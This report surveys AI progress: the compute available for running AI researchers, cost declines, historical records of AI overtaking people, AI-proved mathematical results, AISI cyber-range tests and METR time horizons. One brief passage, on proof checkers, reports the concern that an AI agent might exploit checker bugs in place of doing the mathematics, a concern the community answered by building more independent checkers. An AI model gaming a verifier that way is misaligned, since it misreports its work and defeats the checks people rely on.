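Each time the processors load the model's weights from memory, they can apply them to many users' text. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a user alone on the rack with an 8,000-token prompt gets a 1,000-token answer in about 0.87 seconds. With 870 users, each waits about 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces nearly 600 times as much text. Beyond that point the processors are fully occupied, so doubling the number of users doubles everyone's wait without increasing total output. A user who wants the highest speed therefore has to pay for a rack that could serve hundreds of users at two-thirds of that speed.

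With longer inputs, fewer users fill the rack's capacity. At 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point comes at about 130 users instead of 870. This matters for AI research agents, which carry a long history of files, commands and results from one step to the next. In Artificial Analysis's test, the input averages about 27,000 tokens per request and sometimes exceeds 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that all the NVIDIA Blackwell chips in existence at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second in reply to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million in reply to 128,000-token prompts. The same hardware therefore has one-fortieth of the capacity for long agent sessions that it has for short questions.

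Newer hardware can also run more agents on the same amount of power without making any single agent faster. NVIDIA reports that at 20 and 60 tokens a second, its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 systems.

### From tokens to researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce one AI company could run if its systems were as good at AI research as human experts. They divide the tokens that OpenAI's inference compute can generate in a day by the tokens that a model needs for one researcher's day of work:

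10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The divisor comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They vary only the divisor, so the full uncertainty is somewhat wider. The calculation also assigns all of OpenAI's inference compute to research, leaving none for customers.

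Its main assumption is that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's. If they needed a hundred times as much for a day's work, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

Epoch AI's 2025 article estimated that OpenAI's token output was equal to the work of 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The method divides the tokens OpenAI generated in a day by the tokens in a human working day. OpenAI's chips could have generated between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day, which agrees fairly well with the 20 trillion or so implied by the number of messages ChatGPT sent. Estimates of the tokens in a working day differ more. At the speed of human thought, eight hours come to about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's daily output equal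 to the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

An older method divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI notes that this would give OpenAI the equivalent of only about 100,000 workers. The same computers therefore amount to 100,000 people or 80 million, depending on how computing is converted into workers, and nobody has a good way to choose among the conversions until AI systems can do the whole job.

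*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) finds only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods calculates how many workers the revenue of AI companies, about $90 billion a year, would pay for. It also assumes that each worker writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or about 100 a second during a 40-hour week, so a working day takes almost six times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume. The revenue method measures how much work customers buy. The size of an automated research staff is limited instead by how much a company could produce if it used its computers for nothing else, which is what Chan and colleagues estimate.

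Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, since the supply of this memory limits the production of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that memory could be enough to run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models. Li and Bye equate these with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. These figures cover all new chips worldwide, some of which may wait for data centres, and they count hours, not the quality or pace of the work.

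### The same capacity at two speeds

Chan and colleagues' figures also make it easy to separate speed from capacity. Writing 500,000 tokens in eight hours requires a speed of about 17 tokens a second. A system that wrote 170 tokens a second would produce the same text in under 50 minutes.

Ten trillion tokens a day is about 116 million a second, enough to run 6.7 million systems at 17 tokens a second each. They work around the clock, so each does three eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, and together they do the work of 20 million people. At 170 tokens a second, the same supply is enough for only 670,000 systems, but each does 30 such days of work every 24 hours, so the total capacity is the same. A project that would take people a hundred working days, with steps that must be done in order, would take the slower systems 33 days and the faster ones a little over three. In practice, a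 company would get fewer than 670,000 of the faster systems, because serving each user quickly wastes capacity.

A single headcount doesn't show this choice, so it's more informative to state the number of copies and their speed separately, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) did. It predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. The forecast equates this speed with 500 words a second, or roughly 660 tokens, which is eleven times the higher speed in Artificial Analysis's test. The prediction depends on specialised chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

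### The price of a given performance

If the same work becomes cheaper, a company can run more AI researchers on the same budget. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 in wages, and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 can do it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

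Hardware accounts for a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. That leaves a roughly ninefold yearly fall to be explained by other factors, including better software, smaller models, chips better suited to running models, and lower profit margins. Some of it may not reflect efficiency, because investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, as Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, points out.

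Prices have also fallen unevenly. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. For a newly reached level of performance, the yearly rate was 75-fold at first but only 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had found an even wider spread, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which rates differed greatly even within mathematics, from 24.5-fold a year on one set of competition problems, MATH 500, to 3.23-fold on a harder set, AIME 2024. A developer therefore can't assume that the rate for one task applies to research.

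Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, which uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusts them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, while the unadjusted price fell by only about 10%. Much of the difference from the 13-fold figure is probably because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu estimates a typical price across the market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimated decline.

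Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and their token use has grown faster than the price per token has dropped. This is consistent with Roodman and Bye, whose cost per question already includes the extra tokens. The price of older levels of performance can fall very low while buyers spend the savings on newer models that use more tokens per answer. An AI company could likewise staff its automated research with a huge number of copies of last year's model or with fewer copies of the best model available. If research needs the best model, the 13-fold rate overstates how fast the workforce would grow.

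Chan and colleagues write that under full automation, even today's efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The time required depends heavily on which rate of price decline is used. If the workforce grew as fast as prices fell, a hundredfold increase would take eight months at 900-fold a year, about 22 months at 13-fold, and a little over six years at Zhu's rate.

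### How fast the stock of compute is growing

Workforces also grow because companies buy more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Companies did this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

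Capacity for running agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in compute over the same year. The inference figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which limit how fast a model can generate text. Demand may be growing even faster, since the number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year. A company that wants to run millions of AI researchers may therefore have to take chips away from paying customers.

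The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% in about two years. After that, they could sustain fivefold growth only if the whole industry added compute faster. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. The acceleration would also take time, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

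Whitfill and Cunningham cite a METR paper on a slowdown in the growth of training compute among the reasons AI capabilities might decelerate, but they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. By definition, a software intelligence explosion doesn't need more chips. But software has improved during years when companies had several times more compute for experiments each year, and it may improve more slowly without that growth.

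### More tokens and more discoveries

Token counts measure how active AI systems are, not how much useful work they do. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, but the agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen. Counting only the tokens that models write excludes this rereading, but it still doesn't measure useful work. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Epoch AI's assumptions imply that about a million per employee per day were output. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, Meta would have gained two expert researchers per employee. It clearly didn't, because current models can't yet do everything an expert does.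 In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Better models would close that gap, but the researchers would still need computers for their experiments. In late 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used 44% of it to run models. The rest, equal to some 620,000 chips, went to training and experiments. If 20 million AI researchers shared those chips, there would be about 30 researchers per chip, whereas a staff of a few thousand people has more than a hundred chips per person. The AI researchers could partly compensate by spending more time planning each experiment, reusing old results or finding tests that need less computing power. But 20 million of them would still produce far less than 20 million times what one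 well-equipped researcher does, even if they could do all the work in parallel.

Experiments also limit speed, an example of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. If two hours of an eight-hour research day are spent waiting for a model to train, a system that does the rest ten times as fast finishes the day's work only about three times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that full training runs of frontier models can last three months or more. Faster researchers could shorten these runs by finding more efficient training methods, or avoid some of them by improving an existing model, but nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

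## Records of fields in which AI overtook people

The dates on which programs overtook people in particular fields are better evidence of what AI systems can do than prices or token counts, and some of the records go back to the 1950s. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, examined the records of six fields to find out how long machines took to cross the human range. A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, applied their template to poker.

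| Field | Start | End | Years | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 | Elo rating |
| English draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | 33 to 38 | games against people |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the top-ranked player | over 30 | Go ranks, then games |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, high professional | about 20 | games against people |
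| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below expert | 2016, expert | 20 (the study gives 10) | diseased and healthy eyes identified correctly |
| Poker (limit hold 'em) | 1997, better than average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 | games, then a computed strategy |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 | images labelled correctly within five guesses |

The times range from three years to almost fifty. Some fields did take longer than others, but part of the spread comes from where each study placed the two ends of the human range.

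### Where the human range begins and ends

Chess has the best scale for comparing programs with people, the Elo rating. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts a program at about 800, and the end to 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902. The end date is fairly reliable, but the start date isn't, because Moravec gave no source and another unsourced chart has a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 doesn't count as the end of the crossing, since winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall.

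Early Go programs didn't play in tournaments, so they had no ratings. For the claim that they had passed beginners by 1987, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which is odds of about eight to one. If odds multiply from one opponent to the next, as rating systems assume, the newer version was better than Ke Jie as long as the May version would have beaten him in more than 11% of games. Given the May result, 2017 seems a safe date for when AI had overtaken the best human player.

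The draughts and StarCraft studies compared people and machines through direct play because they had no common rating for both. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts Arthur Samuel's 1956 program as a beginner, partly because IBM's share price reportedly jumped when shareholders saw it play. The study's end point for the crossing is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook had matched the best player but hadn't beaten him in that match. AI Impacts calls the study's data somewhat unreliable.

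The evidence for the StarCraft dates is weaker still. In the table in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) labels the end point "superhuman", but his evidence is that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The start date comes from private conversations with people who write programs for the original 1998 game, whereas AlphaStar played the sequel.

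Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. A good test has high sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it catches) and high specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears). In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averages the results of 14 ophthalmologists and finds 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it missed fewer diseased eyes than the experts but raised more than three times as many false alarms. In late 2016 a Google system performed about as well as eight ophthalmologists, and at one setting it reached 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. Johnson writes that this took about ten years, but the 1996 and 2016 results are twenty years apart. A 2007 system did worse than the 1996 program on both measures,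 though on different photographs, and most of the improvement seems to have come at the very end.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program made five guesses about each picture and scored if one was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained human level at the median of five people, who scored from 74% to 89%, and the trained level at the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. A network called AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a deeper network passed the trained level three years later, in 2015, with 4.5%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different milestones, with a beginner at about twice the annotator's error rate and "superhuman" at half of it, and finds that AI took four years to get from one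 to the other, from 2013 to 2017.

AI took three years to cross the range of human skill on ImageNet and 49 years in chess, but the two ranges aren't equally wide. The chess range runs from beginners to a world champion who has played since childhood. The ImageNet range is narrow because nobody has spent a lifetime training to label its photographs. Machines had also needed more than 14 years of work on image classification to reach the bottom of that range.

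The fields in the table with late start dates have short crossing times, but this is weak evidence that crossings are getting faster. Most of these studies date from 2020 and cover only fields in which machines had already reached a high level. A field that machines entered in 2012 could be included only if they crossed it within eight years, so slower crossings that began that year are missing.

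### The problem of scale

Crossing times have an advantage over most measures of progress because they need only two dates, which stay the same however the levels in between are numbered. But whether progress was steady or accelerating depends on the numbering. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithmic and every 400 points stand for a tenfold increase in the odds of winning.

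Between 1957 and 2006 the best program's rating rose by about 2,100 Elo points, an average of 43 a year. If the rise was steady, progress was linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds against a fixed opponent, which improved about 180,000-fold, doubling every 2.8 years. Ord warns that general measures of AI progress have the same ambiguity, and that researchers often don't discuss which scale is the natural one, or whether there is one.

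On either scale, passing the human record made no visible difference to how fast chess programs improved. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a gain of 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year, which was much the same pace as before programs passed the record.

### Hardware, algorithms and data in the older cases

Chess is the only case in which someone has tried to separate the effects of computing and algorithms by experiment. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* set old and new versions of the program Stockfish against each other in matches of 100 rounds, with different amounts of thinking time. Extra computing accounted for 189 Elo points of a total gain of 379 or 631, depending on how the total is counted, which leaves 50 to 70% for better algorithms. The experiment used fast games, and according to the write-up, the result may not hold for long ones.

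In poker a new algorithm seems to have mattered most. Programs of the early 2000s lost to good players who spotted their habits. From 2007 the University of Alberta's programs used counterfactual regret minimisation. The program goes through the possible situations in a game over and over, calculates how much better it would have done with each action it didn't take (the "regret"), and shifts towards the actions with the most regret. In 2015 a version of this method produced a strategy for two-player limit hold 'em that no opponent can beat in the long run. AI didn't overtake people in games without the betting limit until 2017, or in six-player games until 2019, so poker has no single crossing date.

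The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself. It needed no human games, because the rules of Go determine who has won. StarCraft also has a clear winner, but many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, not because of its strategy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right, though he finds the comparison harder to make than it looks.

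Image classification depended on large amounts of labelled data, which the ImageNet database supplied from 2009. Graphics chips also became fast enough to train deep networks on it. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, before AlexNet cut it to about 15%. Google's retinopathy system built on the same advances in deep learning. In that field, though, the correct answers are the pooled opinions of several doctors, so a test can show that a program agrees with the panel more often than any single doctor does, but not that it is better than the panel.

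### Mathematics from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, AI systems took about five years to go from school exercises to problems no one had solved. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, and a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems solved about a third of them. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By April 2026 OpenAI had used one of its models to find a new result on Ramsey numbers, according to a timeline from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

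AI then began to solve famous problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this was the first time a language model had settled even a "somewhat famous" problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377.

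Two of the October results belong to theoretical computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by Scott Aaronson, describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can give even slightly better approximate answers to many optimisation problems than the standard methods do. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

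On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are spread out. Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

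According to Torres, *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore poor evidence of what Claude can do alone. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, though most of the problems are less famous. Breadth of knowledge and volume of output also seem to have mattered. One number theorist said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is more than most specialists could have ready to use. In ordinary form, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its 17 million lines of Lean are probably more Lean than people have ever written.

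Nobody could have refereed such a proof by reading it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof about a day after the proof's release. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The unit distance result in May had needed nine outside mathematicians to vouch for it. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician announced a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but four days later mathematicians were still working through it.

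This checking takes little work now because people spent years preparing for it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes workshops at which mathematicians spend whole days translating known theorems into Lean. Each theorem stays in a shared library, so the next proof is easier to write. Alpöge's proof directly depends only on that library.

The checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The community responded by encouraging more independent checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner built one that is formally proven correct.

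AI has now proved conjectures that no person had managed to prove, but proving stated conjectures is only part of mathematics. People chose these problems, some more than a century ago, and Lean can certify that the Riemann hypothesis is true without explaining why. Mathematicians expect to spend months or years extracting the ideas from the proofs.

### Simulated break-ins from April to December 2026

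AI improved even faster at cybersecurity, at least on the tests of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which the attacker must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

A real attack requires many such steps in a row, across several machines, so the institute also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude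 Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap that large by chance more than one time in ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model had solved that range before.

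The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network whose design has been through a security review. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no way in planted by its builders. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether models can find an attack path themselves. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which adds that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

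The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The tests also don't compare the models with the best human attackers, so they don't establish that AI is superhuman in this field the way Rybka's rating did in chess. They do show that, among models released within the same year, results went from no successes to success on every attempt.

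The old and new models faced the same network, so the difference must come mainly from the models and not from an easier test. But more training compute, better data or a better training method can each improve a model, and testing the finished model can't show how much each contributed. As in mathematics, success in cybersecurity can clearly be checked automatically. The attacker either gets control of the machine or doesn't, and the tester can reset a simulated network and repeat the attack as often as the budget allows.

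### Why biology and physical work lag

An automatic check can pick out the successes among many attempts. It also makes possible reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much recent progress has relied on this method, and that performance may level off in fields without such rewards.

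The older histories show that easy checking isn't enough. Checking who had won was as easy for a chess program in 1957 as in 2006, but programs still took 49 years to cross the human range because the computers were slow and the algorithms poor. A system can also sometimes reach the human range without an automatic check. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* judged that programs could already summarise texts about as well as an average person, though unreliably, and those programs had learned mainly from text that people had written. Imitation probably works well up to the level of the people imitated. To go clearly beyond them, a system needs another way to tell better answers from worse ones, and in Go, mathematics and hacking a computer can do the checking.

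In biology the answer usually has to come from an experiment. A chess program that plays one practice game a minute gets half a million results a year from a single computer, whereas a laboratory whose cell cultures take a week gets 52 from each bench. More benches help, but they cost money and need people to run them, and the cells still take a week to grow. Physical work has a similar problem, since a robot practises in real time and can break things. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below people at handling objects except in specific tasks, and although that survey is some years old, the obstacle remains. Ord adds that training data contains little of the knowledge that people can't easily put into words, which is much of what skilled manual work relies on.

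But AI's success depends more on the task than on the field. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became very good at one task in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. Over decades, biologists had worked out about 170,000 structures by experiment, which it could learn from, and had run a regular blind test in which entrants predicted structures before they were published. Most questions about how a new drug will affect patients have no comparable data or test, so researchers using AI still have to wait for the results.

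### Whether a lead spreads to AI research

Machines can gain very large leads over people in single fields, and the time they take varies greatly. None of the older leads made AI research accelerate by itself.

AlexNet's success on ImageNet did change AI research. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls the paper that introduced it one of the most influential on its type of network. Researchers took up deep learning in one field after another because they had learned a method that worked. But AlexNet could only label pictures, and people did all the research that followed. A success of this kind can speed up progress once, as people adopt the method, without starting a loop in which each AI system helps to build the next.

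The leads of 2026 could be different, since the systems that prove theorems also write programs, and some of the theorems are about algorithms. But a theoretical advance may have no practical use. The new 3-SAT algorithms beat exponential time as problems become ever larger, but they may not be faster on problems of the size engineers meet. Williams thinks that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, so faster progress might follow within months. He also takes seriously the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

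## Controlled tests of AI on software and AI research

Some tests give AI systems and skilled people the same programming or research task under similar conditions. These tests provide more direct evidence about AI research than chess ratings or lists of proved theorems, but they measure only what a system can do once someone else has set the task and decided what counts as success.

### How METR computes a time horizon

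The most widely quoted measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in terms of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

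Next, the AI system attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so METR can read the horizon off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

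The formula also shows how much shorter tasks must be for a system to complete them more reliably. If β is 0.6, a system with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks to measure, most of them very short.

AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but a system can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks quickly. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The time horizon therefore measures capability, while speed and capacity need separate measurements.

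METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. In the same evaluation, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying or running more copies would help with the tasks that had mixed results, but probably not much with the ones it always failed.

### From one hour to 27 hours

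In March 2025 the longest measured horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by 20 November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year.

Some of the earlier estimates appear below. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

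| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Other papers quote doubling times of three to seven months, and the figures differ mostly because the papers start the trend at different dates. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow less than fourfold a year at the 196-day rate and about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate.

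The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

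The trend also depends on whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so trends that begin in 2023 or 2024 probably exaggerate how fast the underlying ability was growing. The increase from one hour to 27 hours is above this range.

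That climb is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the calculation is only a rough check. By either estimate, horizons have grown faster than the 2019 to 2025 trend.

Doubling times have shortened, which could be because AI is speeding up AI research, because companies are spending more on training, or because they have found a training method that works especially well on tasks a computer can check. Horizon measurements can't be used to tell which. In the 2025 paper, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to then better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

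### Why long tasks are hard to measure

The intervals in the table widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that would take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If five people each spend a week on one task, METR pays for 200 hours of skilled work to get a single data point, and some of the five may fail.

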